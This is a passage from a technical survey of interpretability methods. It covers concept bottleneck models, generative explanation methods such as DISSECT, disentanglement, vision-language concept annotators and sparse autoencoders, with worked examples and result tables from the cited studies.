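The differences are small, and concept errors were also nearly equal on the first three datasets. On AwA2, the bottleneck model got 33% of the concepts wrong, CoLiDR 36% and GlanceNet 44%. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to the animal photographs, which have cluttered backgrounds and are too few for the VAE to disentangle well. This fits the earlier evidence that reconstruction hurts a model's performance when the background fills much of the image.

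CoLiDR did much better than the bottleneck model in a test of which parts of the image the concepts come from. The researchers made heatmaps for easily located concepts in CelebA and measured their overlap with the correct regions, where 1 is a perfect match. The overlap was 0.74 for CoLiDR's two most important coordinates and 0.31 for the bottleneck model. For all concepts, the scores were 0.63 and 0.24.

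But high accuracy does not show that CoLiDR's coordinates are the true factors. If the VAE returned a rotated code, the weighted sums could often undo the rotation and predict the concepts just as well. The explanation "black hair consists of coordinates 12 and 40" would then refer to two mixtures of factors. Someone also has to work out what the coordinates mean, because only the concepts have labels. The model for dSprites has 64 coordinates for a handful of factors.

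### DISSECT: several reasons for one decision

GlanceNets and CoLiDR are new classifiers, whereas *DISSECT* (Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses a generative model to explain an existing classifier. It takes an image and produces several series of altered versions. Each series gradually changes the classifier's answer, and each should do so by changing a different property. For example, a picture of a harmless skin lesion might become more likely to be classified as melanoma in one series as its border grows jagged, and in another as its colour becomes uneven.

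Training combines several requirements:

1. A generator receives an image, the number of a path and a target probability, such as 0.8 for "melanoma". It has to alter the image so that the classifier's output matches the target.
2. A second network, the discriminator, tries to tell the altered images from real ones, which pushes the generator to make them realistic.
3. If the target equals the classifier's output for the original image, the generator should return that image. It should also be able to reverse its own changes.
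4. A third network, the concept disentangler, compares the images before and after a change and guesses which path the generator used. Training penalises the generator if the paths are hard to tell apart.

The system needs only the classifier's probabilities and gradients, not concept labels or example sets. It can therefore reveal concepts that an analyst using TCAV would not have thought to test.

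Ghandeharioun and colleagues first tested DISSECT on a Shapes3D classifier that answered "yes" if the object was red or the floor was cyan. DISSECT found both ways to get a "yes". An earlier method, which they had extended to allow several paths, used both of its paths for the same change. A separate classifier could perfectly tell apart the paths of a modified β-TCVAE, but the original classifier gave the intended answer for only 50% of the β-TCVAE's altered images, compared with 98.7% for DISSECT. The β-TCVAE's clearly separated paths were therefore of little use in explaining the original classifier's decisions.

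In another test, the researchers created over 2,600 skin images in which surgical markings appeared more often next to melanomas. DISSECT found the shape and colour changes a dermatologist would look for, but also showed that the classifier responded to the markings. The researchers then trained a smile classifier on CelebA images selected so that every smiling person had blond hair or a fringe. One of DISSECT's paths made the hair blonder and the other added a fringe.

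These demonstrations are convincing, but the researchers had planted the biases and knew what to look for. Ghandeharioun and colleagues say that the method does not guarantee finding every bias or producing meaningful concepts, and they had not tested whether people could interpret the paths. The disentangler also requires only that paths be distinguishable. A path that changes the floor colour and one that changes both the floor and object colours would meet this requirement, although the second mixes two factors. For an image with a red object and a cyan floor, the mixed path would even be correct, because both colours must change for the classifier's answer to become "no".

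### Penalising everything except the concept

A model does not need a decoder to keep its concepts separate. Almudévar and colleagues add a penalty to an ordinary bottleneck model for any information in a concept's value that the true concept does not explain. Let zⱼ be the value for concept cⱼ. Their minimal concept bottleneck model maximises

log q(y | z) + β Σⱼ log q(cⱼ | zⱼ) − γ Σⱼ KL(p(zⱼ | x) ‖ q(zⱼ | cⱼ))

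summed over the training images. The first term rewards predicting the label and the second rewards predicting each concept, as in joint training. The third compares two distributions for the same value, one that the encoder computes from the whole image and one that depends only on the true concept. They can match for every image only if zⱼ contains nothing but the concept.

For a yes-or-no concept, the second distribution is a bell curve centred on 3 if the concept is present and on −3 if it is absent. The first and second distributions both have a standard deviation of 1, so the penalty is half the squared distance between their centres.

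For the two bird species that differ only in an unannotated eye ring, a joint model can give "black wings" a value of 4 for one species and 2 for the other. Both values are one unit away from 3, so the average penalty is 0.5, while a value of 3 for both would have no penalty. The random noise also makes the two species harder to tell apart, so the label loss can fall by at most about 0.34. Hiding the ring's colour in the "black wings" value can therefore lower the total loss when γ = 0.5, because the weighted penalty is only 0.25, but not when γ = 1, because the weighted penalty is then 0.5.

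The fixed centres also make corrections simpler. A person who confirms black wings sets the value to 3, without looking up a percentile. For a continuous concept, the centre is three times the true value, so the centre for a heart of scale 0.7 would be 2.1.

Almudévar and colleagues tested the penalty with some properties left unannotated. For Shapes3D, the task was again to recognise the shape from the object's colour and size, and the unannotated properties were the floor and wall colours. For the birds, they annotated only 12 randomly chosen groups of attributes. The true concepts leave some uncertainty about the unannotated properties, and "extra information" below is the share of that uncertainty that the learned values remove.

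| Model | Shapes3D, extra information | Shapes3D, correct | Birds, extra information | Birds, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint bottleneck | 18.1% | 100% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Minimal, low γ | 2.5% | 100% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Minimal, medium γ | 0.2% | 32.2% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| Minimal, high γ | 0.0% | 30.1% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

The second row shows that the measure can miss the most important leakage. With a low γ, the model discarded almost everything about the floor and walls, but it still recognised every shape from values meant to contain only colour and size. Only a stronger penalty removed the information about shape, and accuracy then fell to little better than guessing.

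On the bird data, the strongest penalty lowered task accuracy by about four percentage points and still left more than half of the extra information in place. Concept accuracy barely changed, from 96.3% to 95.8%. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the lower task accuracy is not a defect, because the lost predictions relied on information that the concepts did not name. That is reasonable if the model is used for explanation, but the loss still matters to someone who mainly wants the right species. The penalty does make correcting concepts more reliable. In an ordinary bottleneck model, correcting many concepts sometimes increased the error, while the minimal models with a low or medium γ generally responded best.

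Galliamov and colleagues use a broader penalty, on all the information that the learned concepts contain about the image. This can be split into two parts:

I(x; ĉ) = I(c; ĉ) + I(x; ĉ | c)

The first part is information about the true concepts, which the model should keep, and the second is everything else. Almudévar and colleagues penalise only the second part, while Galliamov and colleagues penalise both and rely on other terms in the objective to preserve the first.

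Their results look better, since the penalty generally doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. On the birds, every kind of bottleneck they tried became more accurate. A joint model's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.7%, while its oracle impurity score fell from 4.7% to 2.0%. On AwA2, accuracy rose for some models and fell slightly for others. The results may differ from those of the minimal models partly because a model trained with the full list of annotated bird attributes has less need for extra information. When Galliamov and colleagues removed the most predictive half of the concepts, the penalty lowered the impurity score only from 16.3% to 13.3%.

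It is also unclear whether the penalty works for the reason they give. It is supposed to increase compression, but they report that ordinary bottleneck models sometimes compressed the image more than the penalised ones. Varying the penalty's strength over six values gave no clear pattern. The improvement in accuracy may therefore come from some other effect on training.

### Does interpretability require disentanglement?

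All these designs assume that separating information makes a model easier to understand. Marconato and colleagues (2023) test that assumption by asking whether a person could apply the names of their own concepts to the model's coordinates without changing what the names mean. This requires the coordinates to align with the person's concepts, even if those concepts differ from the factors that generated the image.

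Disentanglement is not enough for this, as the coordinate with the scrambled heart sizes showed. Even a coordinate with a simple relation to its concept can have the wrong name. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) gives the example of a model whose internal concepts have Latin names. Its "unum" means what a user calls "zero", and its "nulla" means "one". The model uses the names consistently, so its computation is unaffected, but a user who trusts them will swap zero and one in every explanation. To make the names match the user's meanings, either the designer has to fix the meanings before training, as in a bottleneck model, or someone has to match and rename the concepts afterwards with a probe.

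Whether disentanglement is necessary depends on what the word means. Suppose a person's concepts are the temperature and redness of a piece of metal. Heating metal makes it redder, and in suitable units

redness = 0.8 × temperature + other causes, such as paint

One model has a coordinate for each concept. Another has one coordinate for temperature and one for the redness that temperature does not explain, so its two coordinates are independent.

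| Piece of metal | Temperature | Redness | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, unpainted | 1.5 | 1.2 | (1.5, 1.2) | (1.5, 0) |
| Cool, painted red | 0 | 1.2 | (0, 1.2) | (0, 1.2) |

The two pieces are equally red, but the second model's second coordinate differs between them, so a person who calls that coordinate "redness" will misread the hot metal. The first model's coordinates are correlated, yet each depends only on the concept it is named after. A person needs a coordinate to stay the same as long as its concept does. This does not require statistical independence, which interferes here.

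Even this requirement is stricter than necessary, and block-wise alignment relaxes it. If a VAE rotates its axes by 45 degrees and describes a heart's position along two diagonals, most people will still understand it. An axis that mixes position and scale is much harder to understand, and one that mixes nose shape and sky colour is harder still. Alignment can also be approximate, and it matters only for concepts that appear in the explanations. For example, a model that judges whether apples are ripe needs an aligned "red" but not an aligned "blue".

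Alignment also has limits. Setting the first model's temperature coordinate to 1.5 will raise its redness coordinate only if the model also represents the causal link between them. Otherwise, the coordinates will represent hot metal that has not changed colour, even though both matched a person's concepts before the change. People can also misunderstand a perfectly aligned explanation because it is too long or they are not paying attention.

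Correlation also makes alignment harder to learn. Fokkema and colleagues allow concepts to cause one another, but the simplest form of their guarantee that coordinates are matched to the right concepts applies only when every pair of coordinates has a correlation below 1/14 (about 0.07). Temperature and redness have a correlation of 0.8, far above that limit. The method may still work for them, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

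Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that GlanceNets, their own earlier design, also do not meet the 2023 standard. GlanceNets align coordinates with the factors recorded in a dataset, but a doctor and a patient may need different concepts to understand the same diagnosis. Labels from crowd workers do not establish what a particular user means by a word. The researchers suggest training the model on general labels first, then adjusting it with a few labels from the person who will use it.

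The number of labels needed to match a representation to a person's concepts depends on whether the two are already aligned. For ten yes-or-no concepts, Marconato and colleagues estimate that an unaligned representation could require up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 examples, one for each combination. An aligned representation needs only about ten, because changing each concept once is enough. Checking the result is harder because existing measures of disentanglement do not suit concepts that influence one another, such as temperature and redness.

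## Do large pretrained models remove the need for concept labels?

Large pretrained models have reduced the number of concept labels that people need to supply, but some labels are still needed to get accurate concepts and to check them. A vision-language model, which has learned from images and text together, can replace the human annotator of a concept bottleneck model by labeling photographs with concepts that someone describes in words. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can search a large model's activations for concepts that nobody has named, an approach similar to unsupervised disentanglement.

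### Concept scores from image-text similarity

The vision-language model CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce vectors in the same space. To score a photograph for "a red object", a program encodes the photograph and the phrase and computes the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

score = (image vector · text vector) / (length of image vector × length of text vector)

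Real vectors have hundreds of coordinates, but suppose they had two, and a picture of a red ball had the vector (3, 4), "a red object" had (4, 3) and "a blue object" had (5, 0). The picture's score would be 24/25 = 0.96 with "a red object" and 15/25 = 0.6 with "a blue object", so it matches "a red object" better.

Three kinds of bottleneck model use such annotators in different ways:

- **LaBo** ("language in a bottle") passes the similarities straight to a linear label predictor.
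- **Label-free CBMs** train a concept layer to reproduce the similarities, then train a label predictor on its outputs.
- **VLG-CBMs** use yes-or-no labels from Grounding DINO, a detector that searches an image for whatever a phrase describes and draws a box around it.

A language model can also write the list of concepts. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, give examples from lists that earlier researchers generated for the CUB bird dataset. The examples include "a Mohs hardness of 10", which describes a mineral, and "loud, rasping voice", which no photograph can show.

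### How good are the borrowed labels?

To test the labels separately from the lists, Debole and colleagues gave every model the same list of concepts, taken from the datasets' annotations. The tasks were to detect a red pill-shaped object in Shapes3D, to predict a celebrity's gender from 39 other attributes in CelebA, and to identify bird species in CUB. They compared the three models with a bottleneck model trained on the datasets' labels.

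The table gives each model's task F1 score (which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1) and its average AUC for the concepts. The last column comes from *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping group.

| Data and source of concept labels | Task F1, 2025 | Concept AUC, 2025 | Concept AUC, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, true labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
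| Shapes3D, label-free CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| CelebA, human labels | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| CelebA, label-free CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| CUB, human labels | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| CUB, label-free CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| CUB, VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

Taken literally, an AUC of 0.31 is worse than guessing, which scores 0.5. The task scores barely changed between the two studies, so they probably used similar models but calculated AUC differently. The 2025 paper says it used the ordinary ROC curve, but its values look more like areas under a precision-recall curve. On that measure, guessing scores about the share of positive labels, which is 0.14 for Shapes3D and 0.20 for CUB.

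The main finding holds with either set of numbers. On Shapes3D and CelebA, the label-free CBM did well on the task, but its concepts were much less accurate than those of the model trained on the datasets' labels. On CUB, the best machine-labelled model scored 0.91 on the concepts, fairly close to the 0.97 of the model trained on the dataset's labels.

The annotators' own accuracy varied just as much. Debole and colleagues also tested LLaVA-Phi3, a small vision-language model that answers questions about images. Its precision, the share of its positive labels that were correct, was 92% on CUB but 13% on Shapes3D, about the same as random labels. The model's training images surely included colours and shapes, so the researchers suspect that the computer-drawn scenes in Shapes3D were too unlike those images.

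The prompt may have caused another problem, because it gave LLaVA-Phi3 the image's class before the question about the concept. For CelebA, the class was the person's gender, which the bottleneck model would have to predict. Answers about lipstick or a moustache could therefore have been based on the stated gender instead of the face. The bottleneck trained on these answers had a leakage score of 0.99 out of 1, the highest in the study.

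### Accurate predictions from meaningless concepts

A label predictor can do well with poor concepts because it doesn't need to use them as concepts. Like the second network in the earlier zebra example, it can adjust its weights to make up for a change of directions, even to arbitrary ones, as long as there are enough of them.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that if the activations lie in a flat subspace with m dimensions, a label predictor can recover the original network's output exactly using at least m random directions. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, bottlenecks with named concepts were only slightly more accurate than bottlenecks with the same number of random directions.

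To expose this, they replaced the trained label predictor with a fixed rule that gives the right class when the concepts are right. They used a version of Elements, the computer-drawn dataset from the TCAV tests, with one object per image and 36 classes.

| Source of concept labels | Concepts correct | Classes correct, trained predictor | Classes correct, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% changed at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
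| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

None of the failures showed in the results from the trained predictors. Grounding DINO's 85% accuracy overstates how well it detected concepts, because most concepts are absent from any one image and the detector often missed those that were present. With the fixed rule, its model did barely better than guessing.

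The first row shows that wrong labels need not ruin a concept. What matters is whether the errors follow a pattern that the network can learn. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that training still finds the right concept if

average of (machine label − true label) × activation = 0

for every activation. Suppose an activation is 1 for pictures with water and −1 for the rest, half of each, and an annotator wrongly reports a boat in 10% of all pictures. If the false boats fall equally on water and land, the average is 0.05 − 0.05 = 0. If they all fall on water, it is 0.1, and the model learns that water is part of what "boat" means. Collecting more labels from the same annotator would not help.

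### Stronger annotators, or a few human labels

One objection to these results is that annotators have improved. Debole and colleagues raised this objection themselves in 2025, when they left larger models to future work because of their cost. The 2026 tests only partly address it. DINOv3 did slightly better than the older CLIP on Elements, but neither study used one of the large multimodal models of 2026. Those models would probably do far better on a question as simple as the colour of a wall, so the poor results on Shapes3D are weak evidence of how they would perform.

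Even a stronger annotator has to apply concepts the way the user does, for example when deciding whether a rufous belly counts as red. Someone has to label at least a few images to check this.

*Concepts Worth Having* tests how far a few labels can go. Its method takes the embeddings of a pretrained model, which are the vectors it computes for images, and ignores that model's opinions about concepts. People label some images, and a Gaussian process spreads their labels to images with similar embeddings. The weight of a labelled image depends on its distance d from the new one:

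similarity ∝ exp(−d² / 2ρ²)

where the method learns the length ρ from the data. An image at distance ρ has a similarity of 0.61, and one at 3ρ has 0.01. The process also estimates its own uncertainty, so it can ask people to label the concepts it is least sure about.

The table shows concept AUCs with 340 labelled images, which is between 0.7% and 7% of the training set, depending on the dataset. The skin images come from a medical collection whose concepts are seven types of lesion.

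| Source of concept labels | Shapes3D | CelebA | Skin lesions | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model only, best of three methods | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| 340 labelled images, ordinary bottleneck | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 340 labelled images, DINOv3 embeddings | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| All training images, ordinary bottleneck | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

On three of the four datasets, an ordinary bottleneck trained on 340 labelled images predicted concepts more accurately than any model that got its labels from a vision-language model. The vision-language labels were almost useless for skin lesions, where human labels are expensive because they require an expert.

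The embeddings explain much of the performance in the third row. On CelebA and the skin images, a linear probe on the same DINOv3 embeddings did as well as the Gaussian process. For these tasks, the pretrained model was more useful as a source of representations than as an annotator.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

SAEs dispense with the list of concepts as well as the labels. They rest on the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, each as a direction in its activations, and that only a few are active for any one input. An SAE tries to recover these directions. Its encoder turns the activations x into a long list of numbers z, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds x by adding up directions dⱼ from a large dictionary:

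x̂ = Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ

Leaving out a constant term, the basic version is trained to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises codes with many or large nonzero entries. Some newer versions, such as TopK, instead keep only a fixed number of the largest entries.

In the earlier example, two neurons respond to stripes, dots and mesh patterns. Suppose the dictionary has a direction of length one for each pattern, with (1, 0) for stripes, (0, 1) for dots and (0.71, 0.71) for mesh. For activations of (0.7, 0.7), "stripes 0.7, dots 0.7" and "mesh 0.99" both give an almost perfect reconstruction. The SAE uses the mesh because its entries have the smaller sum, 0.99 instead of 1.4. This is correct if the picture shows a mesh, but not if it shows stripes and dots together.

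An SAE and a VAE both compress and rebuild their input without labels, and both need a preference that singles out one code among many. They differ in most other respects:

| | VAE | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Images or other raw data | Activations of a trained network |
| Size of the code | Usually much smaller than the input | Often 16 to 64 times larger |
| Decoder | A nonlinear network | A weighted sum of directions |
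| Preference | Codes close to a fixed prior, with independent coordinates | Few active features at a time |

Sparsity lets an SAE represent correlated concepts, which the usual VAE prior discourages. But sparsity doesn't guarantee that the SAE finds the right features. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out that an SAE gives one sparse description of the activations, and that there may be others even when its features are readable.

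### Four known concepts in two language models

Checking an SAE's features requires data with known concepts. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a grammar to generate about 380,000 training sentences with four labelled concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They ran the sentences through the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B and trained several kinds of SAE on the activations. They also varied how often positive sentiment and science occurred together.

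For each concept value, such as "past tense", Mueller and colleagues found the sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature that correlated with it most strongly. Supervised probes matched the concepts much better than any SAE, until the correlation between positive sentiment and science exceeded 0.9. They therefore recommend supervised methods to anyone who already knows which concepts to look for. Publicly available SAEs, trained on large collections of ordinary text, did about as well as most of those trained on the generated sentences.

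The SAEs' DCI disentanglement was high, so most features responded to only one concept. But each concept was usually spread over many features, and a probe typically needed about ten of them to reach its full accuracy, so an analyst who switches off one "past tense" feature may leave nine others in place.

The researchers then tested whether the features could control the concepts one at a time:

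1. Choose the feature that correlates best with a concept value.
2. Set it to five times its highest activation in the training data.
3. Convert the altered code back into activations and run the rest of the language model.
4. Use probes on the last layer to measure how the log-odds of every concept value change.

They define a feature's selectivity as

|change in the intended value| / Σ |changes in the values of other concepts|

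The average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the SAE, the language model and the correlation in the data. For a feature with a selectivity of 0.29, the unintended changes add up to about 3.4 times the intended one, spread over seven to nine values, so each is on average a little under half as large as the intended change. Some individual features were much more selective.

The side effects arose because individual features affected concepts they weren't meant to, not because features interfered with one another. When the researchers changed two features together, the effect was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. For example, if changing a "science" feature raised the log-odds of positive sentiment by 1 and changing a "positive" feature raised them by 4, changing both would raise them by about 5. The side effect here is the increase of 1 from the "science"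 feature, which should not affect sentiment.

A feature can therefore detect one concept and still influence several. Similarly, TCAV's critics found that encoding a concept differs from using it. Mueller and colleagues mention evidence that the features that detect a concept in the input are mostly different from those that control it in the output. Their own test set features to five times their highest observed activation, which may push a network into states it never normally reaches. The test also covered only four categorical concepts in artificial sentences, but these conditions made the concepts easier to separate than they would be in ordinary text.

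### Learning from paired differences

One kind of SAE in the study, the sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE), uses the same kind of weak supervision that helped VAEs. It trains on the difference between the activations for two inputs. If two sentences differ only in tense, subtracting one set of activations from the other removes most of what they share. As with pairs of images, nobody has to label which concept changed.

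Suppose sentiment and tense have perpendicular directions of length one, and a rotated dictionary has two directions halfway between them. The table shows the sum of the absolute values of the code's entries, which the SSAE is trained to keep small.

| What changes between the two sentences | True directions | Rotated by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment only, by 1 | 1 | 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41 |
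| Tense only, by 1 | 1 | 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41 |
| Both, by 1 each | 2 | 1.41 |

Training the SSAE on pairs that differ in one concept favours the true directions. If every pair changes both concepts, training favours the rotated dictionary, which has a single feature for the combination. Joshi and colleagues describe the same limit. The theory guarantees recovery of the variations that occur in the pairs, up to order and scale, so the method cannot separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together.

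In Mueller and colleagues' tests, SSAEs were the best or nearly the best of the SAEs at finding the concepts, and their performance stayed stable however strongly sentiment and domain were correlated. SSAEs were not reliably better at controlling the concepts. On Pythia-70M with weakly correlated concepts, their average selectivity was 0.29, compared with 0.84 for TopK SAEs. The pairs helped identify concepts in the activations but didn't ensure that the rest of the network would treat those concepts separately.

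### SAEs against random features

There is no complete list of the true concepts in ordinary text, so researchers usually judge SAEs by indirect measures. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these measures can detect a bad SAE.

They first created artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When all the directions were equally common, three of the four kinds of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions (BatchTopK found three). The fourth kind, TopK, found 99.9% of the directions.

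In a more realistic version, some directions were far more common than others. All four kinds now explained 71% of the variance, but TopK found only 43% of the directions and the others found 7–9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. Leaving out a rare direction adds little to the average reconstruction error, which is similar to why the VAE has trouble with quiet concepts.

For the second test, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real language models while holding part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. The table shows results for SAEs whose dictionary directions could move only slightly from their starting values. The first row is for JumpReLU SAEs, and the others are for BatchTopK SAEs.

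| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Directions kept near random values |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well a short description predicts when a feature is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of a probe that uses one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The probe result may come partly from the size of the dictionary. With 73,728 features to choose from, at least one is likely to correlate with almost any concept by chance.

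However, training could still change the "near random" directions substantially. They had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, so each could turn by up to 37 degrees. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given concept, and such a turn could raise its similarity with that concept from about 0 to 0.6. Learning the directions does matter, because when they could not move at all, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62.

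Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and explicitly not as a rejection of the method. TopK's near-perfect result in the simpler artificial test also shows that an SAE can find the true directions under favourable conditions.

### Can the benchmarks tell good SAEs from bad ones?

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs. Chanin repeated each test on the same SAE, tracked how the scores changed during training, and compared some of them with the ground truth on synthetic data.

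Two tests that switch off selected features and measure the effect on probes failed badly. When targeted probe perturbation removed many features, scores fell as the SAE trained. In spurious correlation removal, an artificial SAE built from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

The most reliable test was a version of sparse probing, which measures how well a few features predict a known concept. This version uses 113 datasets instead of the original five, but even it could not reliably distinguish similar sparse autoencoders.

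These findings affect how much we can conclude from the random baselines. For a one-feature probe in the original version, Chanin estimates that two single runs must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful, and the gap in the table above is 0.03. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, which reduces the noise, but the test may still be too insensitive to detect what training adds. Chanin believes better benchmarks are possible, with more datasets and less dependence on random choices.

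Another check is to retrain the SAE and see whether the same features appear again. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on less data with one trained on activations for 500 million tokens (words or parts of words). With 5 million tokens, the reconstruction was nearly as good, but only 2% of the features closely matched those of the 500-million-token SAE, rising to 29% with 50 million tokens.

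More data might not raise this share much further. Chanin cites a finding that SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds have only about 30% of their features in common. One possible reason, from research that Ghosh and colleagues cite, is that the features that differ between runs add little to the reconstruction and, as a group, cover much the same directions each time. We would expect this if the SAE could rotate part of its code without penalty, which is the same ambiguity found in VAEs trained without labels.

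### Building a bottleneck from SAE features

Some researchers now combine the two developments. An early design, Discover-then-Name, uses an SAE's features as the bottleneck and names them using CLIP. Users can't choose the concepts in advance, and if a feature is given the wrong name, the explanations repeat the error.

De Santis et al. (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find candidate concepts in an existing classifier. A multimodal language model then names the concepts and labels a selection of images, and a new concept layer learns from those labels. They don't use the SAE's features directly because it is hard to confirm that a feature means what its name suggests. Their models predicted concepts better than earlier bottleneck models and were more accurate on the task when each decision used a similar number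 of concepts.

*AnyBottle* keeps the SAE's features but uses fewer of them. It compares the bottleneck with an unrestricted classifier and repeatedly adds the feature that best explains where the two disagree. The bottleneck can then use a few concepts for easy images and more for hard ones, with accuracy close to the unrestricted classifier's. A short list is easier for a person to check, which matters because random directions can also produce accurate predictions.
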